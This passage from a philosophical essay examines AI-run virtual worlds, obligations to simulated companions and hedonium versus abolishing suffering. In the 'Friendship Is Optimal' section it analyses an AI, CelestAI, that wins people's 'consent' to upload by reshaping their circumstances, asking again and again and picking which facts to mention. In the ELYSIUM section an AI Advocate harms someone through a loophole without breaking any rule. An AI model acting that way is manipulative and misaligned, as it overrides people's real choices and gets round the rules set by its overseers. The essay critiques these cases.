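He also likes the idea of an "undo button" for experiences that a user regrets. In a private universe without conscious characters, the button would affect only its owner. In Ruth's shared harbour, undoing the storm would bring back nine boats but also erase everything her neighbours had done since.

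### Public worlds and worlds with fixed rules

In 2026, Soenke Ziesche and Yampolskiy proposed that governments provide AI-run virtual worlds as a public good. Economists reserve that term for things like street lighting, which nobody can be stopped from using and which don't run down as more people use them. Virtual worlds meet neither condition, because an operator can lock an account and every extra universe takes computing power. Public provision would be more like state schooling. It could stop a company from raising the rent on people whose friends all live in its world, but the government could then shut them out.

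A proposal from an online forum leaves less for an AI to decide. People would first design a simple virtual world, built from polygons and textures like a video game, and fix its rules. For example, one rule could be that nobody can take away another inhabitant's control over pain. People would then give the design to an AI, with the goal of making the conscious experiences in the universe match those of human brains living in that world, with no hidden suffering elsewhere.

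The machine wouldn't need to work out everything people value, because the designers would already have described a world people could live in. The proposal is meant as a lower bound that is better than extinction. It still needs a definition of consciousness precise enough to give to a machine, which nobody has. It also leaves little room for fundamental physics or for people who want to alter their own minds.

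Critics on the forum pointed out that fixing the rules of a world is politics, with the usual disagreements. One doubted that personal controls would protect people much, since everyone can already switch off a computer, yet online harassment continues. Fixed rules would stop the machine from reshaping people's lives as it went along, but they would make any mistake by the designers permanent. Yampolskiy's universes, by contrast, keep adjusting, so the user has to trust whatever makes the adjustments.

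### Private, shared and nested worlds

In Rodley's design, people meet and form communities in a shared "overworld", and everyone also has a private "mini-universe" to arrange as they like. Children grow up with their caregivers in separate "maturity worlds", where they face difficulties but nothing can do them severe lasting harm.

| | Private universe | Shared world | Nested worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
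| Company | Software characters, and any visitors the owner admits | Real people whom nobody designed to suit her | Real people in the common area, anyone she likes at home |
| Conflict | Little in daily life, but wishes about other people remain | Frequent, so people need politics | Mostly about the common area |
| Exit | Depends on the machine, and on her remembering that there is an outside | Possible, but she may leave friends behind | Protected by rule, and she can also retreat to her private space |
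| Protection from abuse | Other people can't reach her, but they can't see what happens to her either | Neighbours can harm her, or notice that someone else is harming her | Fixed rights to leave and to control pain, but private spaces stay hidden |

The main weakness of a private universe is the company it offers. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), an interview study of people in romantic relationships with AI companions, found that most participants began because of trends and recommendations, often from influencers. Others were coping with illness, unemployment or past relationships. One had stopped "dating" an AI whenever its voice didn't suit. These people can enjoy an AI's company and end it without negotiating. That is easier than living with other people, but it also means they never have to adapt to anyone.

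Rodley imagines an overworld where people in a gloomy neon city object to the sight of a cheerful candyland next door. He would let a community run itself as a medieval kingdom, perhaps even with simulated trial by combat, provided that everyone consents and can leave.

Separation doesn't guarantee protection from other people either. *The ELYSIUM Proposal* would give each person a separate utopia and an AI "Advocate" to act on that person's wishes. Rules would forbid unwanted torture and using one utopia as a weapon against another. In the online discussion, a critic imagines Bob, who doesn't want to hurt anyone but believes that an ethical AI must punish heretics such as Steve.

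Bob's Advocate can't act on Steve directly, so it creates OldSteve, a version of who Steve might have become. OldSteve believes he has a duty to exist and consents enthusiastically. He suffers terribly because of how his own mind works, although nobody is torturing him. Steve regards OldSteve as himself in an important sense, so Bob's Advocate has hurt Steve without breaking a rule.

The proposal's author suggested a "cosmic block" that would keep one utopia from knowing about another, except through a few tests, such as whether torture is happening there. Bob's Advocate, for example, wouldn't know that Steve existed. The critic replied that this would require deleting much of people's memories, since Bob already knows about Steve.

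The author also suggested letting people stop a computation in someone else's utopia by destroying an equal amount of their own resources. If everyone had 10 units, ten people who live modestly could destroy 90 of their combined 100 units to wipe out nine people they dislike, and still have enough for themselves.

The critic thinks that patching each loophole is hopeless, because a superintelligence will find more than humans can foresee. He would rather give Steve a say over which wishes about Steve any AI adopts. This addresses the cause of the problem, but it would also prevent Bob's Advocate from adopting some of Bob's sincere moral beliefs. A society would have to decide which of Bob's wishes deserve a machine's help, which is the kind of decision Yampolskiy had hoped to avoid.

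### What people would owe to simulated companions

A private universe can suit one person's values only if nobody else in it has values of their own. If a thousand villagers in Omar's universe have feelings and wishes, the machine has to reconcile 1,001 sets of values, which is the problem Yampolskiy set out to avoid.

Present-day simulated people show how hard it would be to tell whether the inhabitants of a virtual world have an inner life. *Emergence World* (2026) describes AI agents that live in a virtual town, keep diaries and vote at a town hall. A tool lets them record core beliefs in their "soul". The designers instruct them to use it very rarely, to weigh proposals critically and to regard science as the richest calling. An agent that wrote movingly about its deepest convictions would be following these instructions, so its words would be poor evidence of an inner life. They wouldn't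 be evidence against one either, since children have inner lives even though their parents tell them what to value.

The case for consciousness is stronger for what the blog Cold Takes calls digital people, such as a computer simulation of a particular person that reacts to virtual hunger or weather just as the original would. A common argument that such a simulation would be conscious starts with a person whose neurons are replaced one at a time with chips that do the same job. Her behaviour would never change, and it would be strange if her consciousness faded without her being able to notice. Somebody who thinks that consciousness requires living tissue can reject this argument. The argument also doesn't apply to companions that imitate human conversation without working anything like a brain.

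If a character can suffer, her maker needs a justification for letting her suffer. *We might one day create virtual worlds with characters as intelligent as ourselves* (2022), from the University of Essex, starts from the usual view that it is wrong to make free-thinking individuals suffer unless they agree or it prevents something worse. Characters can't agree to be born into a world of suffering, because they don't exist yet. But the essay also argues that beings with free will must have developed morals, which requires that bad things can happen to them. At most, this would justify a world that contains some misfortune, but not misery that Omar ordered for entertainment.

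Uncertainty does not excuse Omar either. If there is a 10% chance that the thousand villagers can suffer, tormenting them all has the same expected number of victims as tormenting a hundred people who certainly can. Some philosophers would also object to judging the case only by its consequences. Chalmers considers a rule that would let someone kill a healthy patient when this saves more lives and nobody will ever know, and he says the rule can still seem immoral even if adopting it would have better consequences. Omar has less excuse than the killer, because tormenting the villagers entertains him but saves no lives.

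A companion who is glad to exist is a harder problem. The discussion of *The ELYSIUM Proposal* includes the example of a man who has a volcano lair full of women made to order. The women consent to living there, although they could have had better lives elsewhere. The proposal's author says that banning their creation would take away lives they would have enjoyed. Many philosophers would answer that people who never exist can't lose anything. And since somebody designed the women to consent, their consent shows little about whether the man treats them well.

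A better safeguard would be to give conscious companions the same right to leave that the owner has, along with accurate knowledge of what is outside. The owner would then have to treat them well enough that they wanted to stay, as people do with their friends in a shared world.

Another solution is to fill private universes with characters that feel nothing, if engineers can learn to make them. This becomes strange when people want children. One writer, whose utopian story is called *everything is okay*, would allow only copies of existing people, and suggests some substitutes for those who want families. In one, a mind without feelings would operate a child's body until a certain age, when a merged version of the parents' minds would take over, so the parents would spend several years raising a child that feels nothing.

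Privacy makes any of these protections hard to enforce. Rodley wants people's private experiences to be inaccessible to everyone else, which would also hide a mistreated companion. An automatic test for suffering could report only a yes or no to the outside, but it would have to be reliable, and it might miss someone like OldSteve.

### Who controls the hardware and the rules

Bartle (2006), in *Why Governments aren't Gods and Gods aren't Governments*, argues that the developers of virtual worlds are not their de facto governments, as lawyers were coming to see them. A government can punish people who drive too fast, but a developer can make a world in which no car can go faster than thirty miles an hour, so there is no speed limit to obey or enforce.

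Rodley wants to use this power to protect people by building the rights to leave and to control their own pain into the world itself, so that no later government could remove them. He would keep such rules few, because future citizens may want to live differently. Developers would have to look for glitches that let people get round the rules.

The people who look after the machines are outside all these rules. Rodley worries that a group of them could become tyrants. A dictator in the physical world needs soldiers and officials, but someone with complete control of a simulation could torment everyone in it without help. Even without a tyrant, a power cut that would be a nuisance in an ordinary town could disconnect citizens from a virtual one altogether.

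His remedies distribute the power more widely. Maintenance workers would live in the virtual world when off duty, so they would suffer from any damage they did. A majority of citizens would have to approve changes to the system after reading a plain-language explanation. Officials inside would control some of the security systems outside, and members of the government would be chosen by lot, like jurors. If people lost the ability to leave, an automatic system would disconnect them. If that failed, the system would restore the world's original settings and, as a last resort, shut down everything except life support.

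These are sensible precautions against a few corrupt workers, but they protect less well against somebody who controls all the hardware, because that person could rewrite the emergency system too. Requiring several independent groups to approve each change would help. If any five of seven groups had to agree, four corrupt groups couldn't change the rules by themselves, but three could block an urgent repair. Restoring the original settings could also kill conscious characters who had come into existence since the world began.

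Yampolskiy thinks private universes would limit the damage from a faulty AI, because each failure would affect only one universe and its inhabitants. This is true if separate systems run the universes and none of them can affect the physical world. But if the superintelligence that manages the physical world failed, every universe would be at risk. Sparrow also objects to depending on that superintelligence at all.

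### People who refuse to enter

Some people would stay in the physical world whatever the virtual worlds were like. Yampolskiy says the physical world should be easier to secure once most people and their complicated preferences have left it. Those who stayed would still have to share it, so they would have to merge their values, a problem everyone else had escaped by leaving. They would also live beside the hardware that everyone inside depended on, so the people inside would have a reason to watch them closely.

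Refusing to enter a virtual world could become harder as more people went in. Suppose one of ten neighbours would enter regardless, another once one person had entered, another once two had, and so on. Each would choose freely given what the others had done, but all ten would end up inside, even if nine of them would have preferred that everybody stay out. Weijers found a similar effect when he told respondents that their families and friends had already entered experience machines.

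People who refused to move into virtual worlds would therefore need more than the right to refuse. They would need doctors, food, land and some say over the machines, even after most taxpayers had moved. In a solved world this might cost very little, since robots could staff a hospital for fifty people. It would be harder to restore the company of friends who had chosen to leave, since nobody could oblige them to come back.

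A legal right to leave is also useless unless someone maintains a habitable place outside. If Ruth has kept her body, she can return to it, though perhaps in a town where nobody else lives. If she is now software, she would need a robot body or a new biological one.

### An AI that asks for consent

Iceman's novella-length fan story "Friendship Is Optimal" depicts how these problems might combine. According to its TV Tropes page, the toy company Hasbro commissions an online game set in the world of *My Little Pony*. The studio's head, Hanna, builds an AI called CelestAI to run the game and gives it a single goal, to satisfy everyone's values "through friendship and ponies". CelestAI offers to upload people's minds so they can live in the game, but it needs their consent.

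The consent condition only stops CelestAI from uploading people who haven't agreed. It doesn't limit how CelestAI gets them to agree. CelestAI understands human psychology, thinks far faster than any person and has growing influence in the physical world. TV Tropes points out that it could arrange events so that almost anyone would consent. In the story, CelestAI denies that arranging events this way is coercion if people's own choices make them more likely to upload. It can also steer someone by choosing which true facts to mention.

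Suppose a man wants to stay outside the virtual world. CelestAI could persuade his friends to upload, let his employer lose its customers, and then tell him how happy his friends are. It would never have to lie to him or threaten him. He would understand what he was agreeing to when he consented, but by then CelestAI would have removed most of his reasons to refuse.

The rule also treats the two answers differently. CelestAI can respond to a refusal by asking again, while TV Tropes notes that agreement counts even if someone gives it in anger or frustration. If a man has a 1% chance of agreeing each time, he has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of refusing 300 requests in a row. A waiting period after each agreement would protect people who spoke in anger, and a limit on requests would protect people worn down by repeated requests. Neither would help someone whose town had emptied, so a better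 rule would also restrict what CelestAI could do to his circumstances.

"Always Say No", a sequel by another writer, follows the people left behind. According to TV Tropes, civilisation has nearly collapsed because most people have uploaded. CelestAI enlists Greg, a former American soldier, to reach people who are now willing to upload. They still have a choice in the sense the rule requires, but the alternative is to stay in a collapsing society.

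The story doesn't have to be realistic to show that a consent requirement can fail without anybody breaking it. It needs only one coherent case in which an AI obtains everyone's consent and still controls the outcome. It can't show how likely such an AI is, or whether real people would give in so easily, because the author decides what every character does.

The blog post *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023) objects that no existing AI resembled CelestAI, because systems such as GPT weren't agents and didn't pursue a fixed goal in the way the story assumes. Some AI systems now are agents, including the inhabitants of *Emergence World*, which make plans and use tools over long periods. The point about fixed goals is still a good reason not to treat the story as a forecast. But an AI wouldn't need a single fixed goal to put pressure on people. If a company rewarded it for each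 new resident, it would have a reason to keep asking people to move in.

The story also can't establish whether life inside is good. Iceman can stipulate that the residents are satisfied, but readers still have to decide whether satisfaction is enough. According to TV Tropes, some fans had to be told that the story was meant as horror, not wish-fulfilment. A reader in the discussion *A tentative dialogue with a friendly boxed super AGI* saw CelestAI's world as a utopia because it preserved much of what people value and many of them seemed satisfied. That reader would choose it over the present world but didn't claim it was the best possible.

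## Futures designed for pleasure or for the end of suffering

The AI in "Friendship Is Optimal" has to satisfy whatever values people hold. Someone who thinks that only feelings matter could give a machine a simpler goal, such as producing as much pleasure as possible or ending suffering. These goals lead to very different futures, and critics often raise an objection to one that applies only to another.

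### Four designs that are easy to confuse

Wireheading stimulates the reward system in an existing person's brain to make them feel wonderful. They remain the same person, and someone still has to feed them.

Hedonium begins with matter. The word comes from Carl Shulman's *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), where it means advanced computing hardware optimised for pleasure. It would need no memories and no connection with anyone who had ever lived. (Some writers say "utilitronium" instead, though EA Forum's *Hedonium* notes that this can also mean whatever a utilitarian ultimately values, such as satisfied preferences.)

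In Pearce's future, people and animals still exist, and their happiness rises and falls without ever turning into unhappiness. A fourth design would only abolish suffering. Negative utilitarians, who think that reducing suffering is the only thing that matters morally, have no duty to do more. Pearce is a negative utilitarian himself, so a world of merely comfortable people would satisfy his ethics, which doesn't require most of the bliss he is known for promising.

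| Design | Who has the experiences | Does happiness vary? | When the work is finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wireheading | People alive now | Hardly | When everyone who wants it has it |
| Hedonium | Nobody we would recognise as a person | No | When no more matter is within reach |
| Pearce's varying happiness | People and animals | Yes, always above zero | Perhaps never, since engineers could keep raising the scale |
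| Abolition only | People and animals | Yes, but never below zero | When nothing suffers |

### How total hedonism leads to hedonium

Hedonism about well-being doesn't by itself favour hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Hedonism is a theory of what is good for a person, and replacing someone with hedonium isn't good for her if she was enjoying her life. The argument for hedonium also needs the total view, which adds up pleasure no matter who feels it.

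Suppose a civilisation has *R* units of energy and *n* ways of using them. It gives *R*₁ units to the first use, which yields *e*₁ units of pleasure (minus any pain) per unit of energy, and so on. The total value is then

*V* = *R*₁*e*₁ + *R*₂*e*₂ + … + *R*ₙ*e*ₙ, where *R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₙ = *R*.

*V* can't be greater than *R* times the largest *e*. If one use is more efficient than all the others, *V* reaches that maximum only when that use gets all of *R*.

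Suppose, using invented numbers, that a civilisation has 1,000 units of energy, and each unit yields 2 units of pleasure in an ordinary town, 50 in a virtual town and 10,000 as hedonium. People ask to keep 10 units of energy for one ordinary town. The town would produce 20 units of pleasure, while hedonium would produce 100,000 from the same energy. That is fifty times the 2,000 that all the civilisation's energy would produce in ordinary towns. A total hedonist therefore has to regard the town as an enormous waste, however happy its people are.

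Shulman gives physical reasons to expect large gaps like these. The Sun puts out many orders of magnitude more energy than life on Earth uses, and very efficient computers could run copies of animal nervous systems using much less energy than the animals do. Designers could then strip the software down to whatever produces pleasure. If a civilisation devoted even a modest share of a galaxy's resources to hedonium, all human and animal life would make up a negligible part of the total.

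Nozick had described a smaller version of the problem, a "utility monster" that gets far more out of every resource than anyone else does. Hedonium is a utility monster that engineers could build. Barabo explains that what is best for a utility monster is also best for the population as a whole, so everyone else has a duty to sacrifice themselves to it.

In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, Pearce (2019) writes that if pleasure counts equally whenever it occurs, a classical utilitarian, who wants the greatest sum of pleasure minus pain, seems to have a duty to work towards hedonium even if it is thousands of years away. Self-copying probes would spread at close to the speed of light and convert everything they could reach, including people and other animals, into hedonium.

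The derivation works only if pleasure has a common unit and a real zero. Without them, it makes no sense to say that hedonium yields 5,000 times as much pleasure as a town. In *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, Ole Martin Moen argues that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a single dimension along which experiences vary. He may be right, but ranking experiences along one dimension doesn't establish that one of them is 5,000 times as good as another.

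It also assumes that pleasures add up without limit. On the saturation view, near-duplicates of the same pleasure add less and less value, so at some point the next unit of energy would do more good in Ruth's town. And it assumes that only pleasure and pain matter, which most of its critics deny.

Hedonium also has to be physically possible. Pearce told Raal that he doesn't believe digital computers will ever be unified minds with experiences. If he is right, a civilisation that used the kind of hardware Shulman describes might convert a galaxy into machinery that felt nothing.

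Pearce thinks hedonium appeals to almost no one partly because people expect to lose their identity in it. He replies that people rarely complain of losing their sense of identity during an orgasm, or wish it would end sooner. But they expect to get their identity back a minute later, which weakens the comparison. He also suggests a compromise in which hedonium fills the universe except for the region where people live.

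### Pearce's programme

In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, Pearce (1995) predicts that genetic engineering and nanotechnology will remove the biological basis of suffering over the next thousand years or so. He also says that the world's last unpleasant experience will be an event with a precise date.

Pearce doesn't think better circumstances could have the same effect. People adapt to good fortune and drift back towards their usual mood, which psychologists call the hedonic treadmill. Pearce attributes this to feedback mechanisms in the brain that evolved because discontent often helped our ancestors pass on their genes. He thinks that with those mechanisms in place, most people would sometimes be bored or depressed even in the Garden of Eden.

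Pearce calls uniform bliss morally legitimate from a utilitarian point of view, but he sets it aside, mostly for practical reasons. Intelligence depends on responding differently to good and bad events, and a brain that finds everything equally rewarding can't do that. A mathematician in that state wouldn't care about a mistake in her proof or smoke coming from the kitchen. Pearce also expects natural selection to work against people prone to permanent ecstasy. Finally, most people want to be happy *about* something, for reasons that seem good to them.

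A solved world would remove much of the practical case. Machines could deal with the smoke, and Pearce concedes that in a civilisation served by robots, people who couldn't look after themselves wouldn't be much of a problem. The main reason left is that people want to be happy about things. That may be enough for a negative utilitarian, who has no duty to maximise pleasure and can let people have whatever kind of happiness they like. A classical utilitarian has less reason to stop there. Pearce says that even strict classical utilitarians must work for varying happiness "for the foreseeable future", which implies that they might later have to replace it with hedonium.

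Differences in happiness can guide action because most choices depend on comparisons. Pearce described to Raal a scale on which experience runs from −10 to +10 today and would run from +70 to +100 in the future. One way to convert a present-day experience *x* is *f*(*x*) = 85 + 1.5*x*. Burning a hand goes from −8 to 73, a dull afternoon from 0 to 85, and praise from Ruth's brother from +6 to 94. Ruth would still have a reason to pull her hand off the stove, because a dull afternoon at 85 is better than a burn at 73.

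The new scale also leaves risky choices unchanged. Suppose Ruth can stay at home, which is worth 0, or take a boat trip that has a 90% chance of being worth 2 and a 10% chance of being worth −10. The trip has an expected value of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−10) = 0.8, so she should go. On the new scale, the trip is worth 0.9 × 88 + 0.1 × 70 = 86.2 and staying at home is worth 85, so she should still go.

The conversion removes everything below zero. Someone in agony today may prefer to be unconscious, but nobody at 73 would. That is an improvement if the agony did no good. But severe pain forces people to drop what they are doing. A burn that felt better than the best moment of anyone's life so far might be less urgent, and Ruth might finish her sentence before reacting to it. Studying people who feel little pain is the obvious way to find out whether a smaller or gentler signal is enough.

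Pearce suggests that engineers could build such a signal by rerouting the nerves that respond to injury from pain cells to cells that produce slightly less pleasure than their neighbours. His other suggestion is to give people artificial devices that detect damage without any feeling, like simple robots that learn to avoid harmful stimuli.

Pearce's proposals for raising the whole scale begin with drugs. In the early 1950s, doctors gave iproniazid to tuberculosis patients at an American sanatorium, and after a few weeks many of them felt exceptionally happy. Most hadn't been depressed before, and the effect didn't wear off with continued use. Pearce wants better drugs that also take weeks to work, because people binge on drugs that reward them quickly, as nicotine does in about seven seconds. He argues that crack cocaine would do much less harm if the rush came ten days after the dose.

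Pearce regards drugs as a stopgap before genetic changes, some made in the cells of living people and some that their children would inherit. These changes would enlarge the mesolimbic dopamine system (part of the brain's reward circuitry), strengthen certain opioid and serotonin pathways, and disable some of the feedback that brings mood back down. Prospective parents would choose a child's usual level of happiness. *The Hedonic Treadmill and Set-Point Theory in David Pearce’s Abolitionist Project* notes that his later work also includes genetic testing of embryos. He told Raal that editing would realistically start with a handful of genes for pain and mood.

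Pearce warns that some of the manifesto's neuroscience is simplistic "to the point of parody". One simplification that could matter a great deal concerns dopamine, which is where the 1995 programme starts. Pearce told Raal in 2025 that the brain's so-called pleasure centres would be more accurately called desire centres, and that the mu-opioid system is most involved in how good things feel. If so, enlarging the dopamine system might make people want everything more than we do without enjoying it more.

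### Bliss without getting stuck

The blog post *Wireheading Done Right* (2016) proposes a design for permanent happiness meant to avoid trapping people in a single state. It distinguishes three kinds of euphoria. Fast euphoria is the excitement of a stimulant or of expecting something great, slow euphoria is the calm of a massage or an opioid, and spiritual euphoria comes from a changed view of the big picture.

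Most attempts at wireheading fail because the brain counteracts them. Each dose has less effect than the last, and withdrawal brings the opposite of what the user wanted. Electrodes seem to avoid this, but they can leave a person stuck in one kind of euphoria. Fast euphoria is especially dangerous because it reinforces whatever the person is doing at the time. People on methamphetamine may repeat the same pleasant task for tens of hours.

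The post's solution is to make each kind of euphoria lead to another. Suppose Ruth wakes up with a fast euphoria of 10 available to her and a spiritual euphoria of 6. Each hour of excitement reduces the first by 1 and increases the second by 1. After two hours both are worth 8, and from then on she would rather do something more contemplative. Spiritual euphoria later makes slow euphoria easier to reach, and a night of slow euphoria restores her appetite for excitement. She is always happy but never wants to stay where she is for long. (The numbers are invented, but the daily cycle is the post's own.)

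This would stop Ruth from spending forty hours on one task, but she could still go through the same three moods in the same order every day for a million years. The post therefore adds that people should keep exploring new states of consciousness. They would earn a living by selling what they found, which would keep them from losing out to "pure replicators", minds that care only about surviving and copying themselves. In a solved world, machines would presumably be better at finding new states too, so the explorers would lose this income. They would then need protection from competitors or a world without competition for survival.

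### Other things that people value

Yudkowsky objects to futures built around happiness on the grounds that people value many other things, and that losing just one of them could ruin a future. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he imagines a mind that has almost all human values but never gets bored. It finds one superb experience and replays it until the end of time. He also imagines a mind that seeks the feelings people enjoy most without caring whether they are about anything real. It feels as though it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. The opposite mistake would be to build a machine that makes real discoveries but feels nothing.

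The pleasure in hedonium would be repetitive, and it would not be about anything. LessWrong's *Fun Theory* likewise warns that maximising only one thing people want would neglect others, including learning, love, challenge and beauty.

Showing that people value many things is easier than showing that losing one would ruin everything. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a life contains pleasure and four other goods, each at a level of 10. If the goods add up, the life scores 50, and losing one lowers the total by only a fifth. A bigger problem for Yudkowsky is that a designer could raise pleasure to 10,000 and remove the other four goods, for a total of 10,000. Pummer (2017) points out that most pluralists, who think that several things are good for people in themselves, agree with hedonists that pleasure is one of them. So a pluralist who adds up goods without limit could also recommend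 hedonium.

If the goods multiply instead, the ordinary life scores 10⁵ = 100,000 and hedonium scores zero. But multiplication is too strict, because a hermit without friends doesn't have a worthless life. More plausibly, extra pleasure matters less to someone who already has plenty, and matters more when it comes from something worth enjoying, as on Parfit's hybrid view. A pluralist can then prefer Ruth's town to hedonium without claiming that a future missing any one good is worthless. Yudkowsky makes that claim about only some goods.

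He also has a reason to expect disaster that holds even if a future's value is just the sum of its separate goods. A machine that gives no weight to love won't leave a moderate amount of it in the world, because it could use those resources to advance its goal further. In the formula for *V*, every use with a lower *e* gets no resources. If designers forgot about love, the future would therefore probably have none, rather than slightly too little.

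This objection is much weaker against Pearce's future, in which people can still fall in love, make discoveries and tire of things. But Pearce also promises them a richer *feeling* of meaningfulness and authenticity, and he told Raal that the more pleasurable an experience is, the more meaningful it seems. Yudkowsky's deluded mind would have all of those feelings, but feeling that Ruth's proof is profound would not correct an error in it.

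### Whether evolution explains the objection away

A hedonist can reply that people believe love and discovery matter in themselves only because evolution made them believe it. Pearce says connections between the older emotional parts of the brain and the cortex attach our happiness to particular objects, and that the objects we care most about tend to be ones that helped our ancestors reproduce. Parents who loved their children for the children's own sake probably raised more of them. That would be so whether or not love had value in itself, so our strong conviction that it does is poor evidence that it does.

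Yudkowsky accepts that evolution happened to give humans their kind of boredom, and he doesn't expect most other possible minds to share it. But he denies that its origin is a reason to give it up. Any standard people use to improve their values also has to come from human brains, so nobody can judge boredom from a neutral position.

The argument from evolution also counts against hedonism. Animals that sought pleasure and avoided pain left more descendants, and they would have done so whether or not pleasure was good. If an evolutionary origin discredits the belief that love is valuable, it seems to discredit the belief that pleasure is valuable too.

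Hedonists can answer that they don't rely on an instinct about pain, because they feel how bad it is. Pearce told Raal that for someone in agony, the badness of the agony isn't an open question. This is a good answer about pain, but hedonism claims more than that pain is bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines hedonism about value as the view that all and *only* pleasure is valuable in itself, and Ruth can't learn from any feeling that nothing else is valuable. She also can't feel that a stranger's pleasure would make up for her pain, which a total hedonist has to believe too.

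Even if evolution discredits people's evidence that anything besides pleasure matters, as a hedonist might argue, love could still matter. People would then be unsure whether it does, and someone who is unsure still has a reason not to turn everyone she loves into hedonium.

The evolutionary argument is weaker against the belief that everyone's happiness counts equally, because natural selection would hardly have favoured people who cared as much about distant strangers as about their own children. But that belief is about what we owe to people, and a civilisation converting itself to hedonium would have to get rid of them.

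### The case for putting suffering first

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of views that give reducing suffering priority over creating happiness. Pearce explained the appeal of these views to Raal using Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city of delights that depends on the torment of one child in a basement. The citizens know about the child and accept the arrangement, but Pearce would walk away from the city.

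Pearce's other example is a genie who offers him pleasure that grows faster than exponentially in return for exponential growth in your suffering. If his pleasure after *t* days is 2 to the power *t*² and your suffering is 2 to the power *t*, then by the fifth day his pleasure is about 34 million and your suffering is 32. A classical utilitarian has to accept the offer, which Pearce finds obscene.

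Both cases mix fairness with the question of whether suffering outweighs happiness. The child in Omelas suffers so that *other people* can be happy, which someone could reject as unfair whatever their answer to that question. A cleaner test gives the pleasure and the pain to the same person. *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* claims that for most of us, no single emotional event is so good that we would accept torture of the same length to experience it. That seems right, and fairness can't explain it because only one person is involved.

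Some suffering-focused thinkers go further. The Center for Reducing Suffering describes a view on which people are mainly trying to satisfy bothersome needs and desires, so there may be no pleasure beyond complete contentment. On this view, Pearce's +100 is no better than being completely content. That is hard to accept, because a wonderful piece of music can seem to make someone feel even better when nothing was bothering her. Defenders of the view can reply that she must have had a need she hadn't noticed.

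Shulman thinks the difference in intensity between our best and worst experiences is an accident of evolution. A deadly injury deprives an animal of all its future offspring, while a single sex act adds very little to the number it can expect, so terror and pain became more intense than pleasure. Engineers wouldn't have to copy that imbalance. By default, he expects that optimised hardware could produce as much pleasure as pain from a unit of energy. Knutsson replies that this leaves out the cost of making the hardware, and that hardware for pain might be cheaper or easier to build.

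People who agree about the engineering could still disagree about how much weight to give pain. Shulman calls hardware optimised for pain "dolorium". Suppose a future contains 3 units of hedonium and 1 unit of dolorium, each yielding 10,000 units of pleasure or pain. A traditional hedonist would score it at 30,000 − 10,000 = 20,000 and want it to exist. Someone who gives pain five times the weight would score it at 30,000 − 50,000 = −20,000 and want to prevent it.

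A reader of Shulman's essay suggested that if a powerful group cared only about pleasure and pain, its rivals could extort resources from it by threatening to create dolorium. This risk gives even traditional hedonists some reason to be careful about announcing their plans.

### The empty-world objection

If only suffering counts, no world can score better than zero, and a world with nobody in it scores zero. A future with a trillion joyful lives and one pinprick would score slightly worse. So it seems a strict negative utilitarian must prefer the painless destruction of everyone to that future.

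Pearce accepts the conclusion in theory. He told Raal that he would press an off-switch for all suffering if one existed, but that in practice he would write the sanctity of life into law. His answer is honest, but it won't reassure people who think pressing the switch would be a catastrophe, because they want more than the assurance that nobody has one.

His more useful reply is that human extinction would leave wild animals starving and eating each other, and only humans or their successors could ever stop that. A negative utilitarian therefore has a strong reason to keep civilisation going. But this reason lasts only while there is suffering left to end. Once nobody suffers, a strict negative utilitarian has no reason to prefer a joyful world to an empty one, and if there is any chance that suffering will return, he has a reason to prefer the empty one.

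Pearce also argues that classical utilitarians may be the greater danger to intelligent life in the long run, since they seem to have a duty to convert everybody into hedonium. This is a fair point against classical utilitarians who raise the empty-world objection, but a pluralist can raise the same objection without being committed to that duty.

People who want to abolish suffering can avoid the objection more simply by rejecting strict negative utilitarianism. Someone who gives suffering a hundred times the weight of happiness would score a world with 1,000 units of happiness and 5 of suffering at 1,000 − 500 = 500, which is better than an empty world. With 11 units of suffering, the same world would score −100, so she would still prefer an empty world to some futures that most people would want. She might also hold that it is wrong to kill people who want to live, whatever the total.

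Pearce adds that abolishing suffering would make civilisation safer. He argues that if everyone learned how to make a highly infectious and lethal virus, only a permanent worldwide tyranny could hope to stop some misanthrope from releasing it, and he claims that people who are happy by nature couldn't even conceive of doing so. He is surely too confident, since a happy fanatic might release the virus in the belief that it would help people, and a happy technician could still release it by accident.

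### Whether challenge, love and grief need suffering

The most common defence of suffering is that people couldn't appreciate happiness without it. Pearce replies that some people have lifelong depression or pain, and it would be cruel to tell them that they aren't really suffering because they have no happy memories to compare it with. Happiness probably doesn't depend on contrast either. Even if it did, a person whose mood varied between +70 and +100 would have plenty of contrast.

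Pearce expects that our descendants may be unable to grasp what suffering was, and he thinks they will be lucky. But this could be dangerous, because they might fail to recognise distress in an animal from another planet or in a new kind of mind they had made by mistake. They would at least need to keep good records of what distress looks like.

History gives some reason to distrust people who defend pain. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* recalls that Zurich once outlawed anaesthesia because its city fathers considered pain a natural punishment for sin, and that in 1847 a New York medical journal published the view that pain was vital to surgery. These people were defending something they had always had to live with. The comparison applies less well to grief, which is about the person who died in a way that surgical pain isn't about anything.

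A challenge needs a real possibility of failure and a person who cares about failing, but neither requires suffering. If Ruth would feel 98 at the summit and 72 after turning back, she has a strong reason to keep climbing. Pearce (2026) says that he wants to abolish involuntary agony, not difficulty, and that people could still take on voluntary hardship. Feats of endurance are an exception, because someone who wants to find out how much pain she can bear can't do it without pain. Abolishing all suffering would take that away from her, but banning only *involuntary* suffering wouldn't.

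Love requires that another person's life makes a difference to how we feel and what we do. Pearce's scale allows for that, and because it spans 30 points and ours spans 20, the difference could be larger than it is now. But Pearce also says the dips needn't be deep, and their depth matters to anyone who wants love to be felt as well as acted on. If Ruth's husband felt 99 when she was well and 98 when she was dangerously ill, she might reasonably wonder how much he cared, even if he drove her to hospital at once.

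Grief is the hardest case. Suppose Ruth's brother dies. In Pearce's future, her mood might fall from 95 to 71 and stay there for months, while she thought about him constantly and lost interest in her work. She would be grieving in nearly every way we could observe. But she would feel better than anyone alive today has ever felt, and many people would be horrified that she could feel that good at her brother's funeral.

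One explanation is that we imagine someone today feeling that way, which would mean that she didn't care. For Ruth, 71 is almost as low as feelings can go, so she may care roughly as much as anyone can. But some people will think that a death is bad, and that only a feeling that is itself bad fits it. If they are right, grief requires suffering, and a world without suffering would lack something of value.

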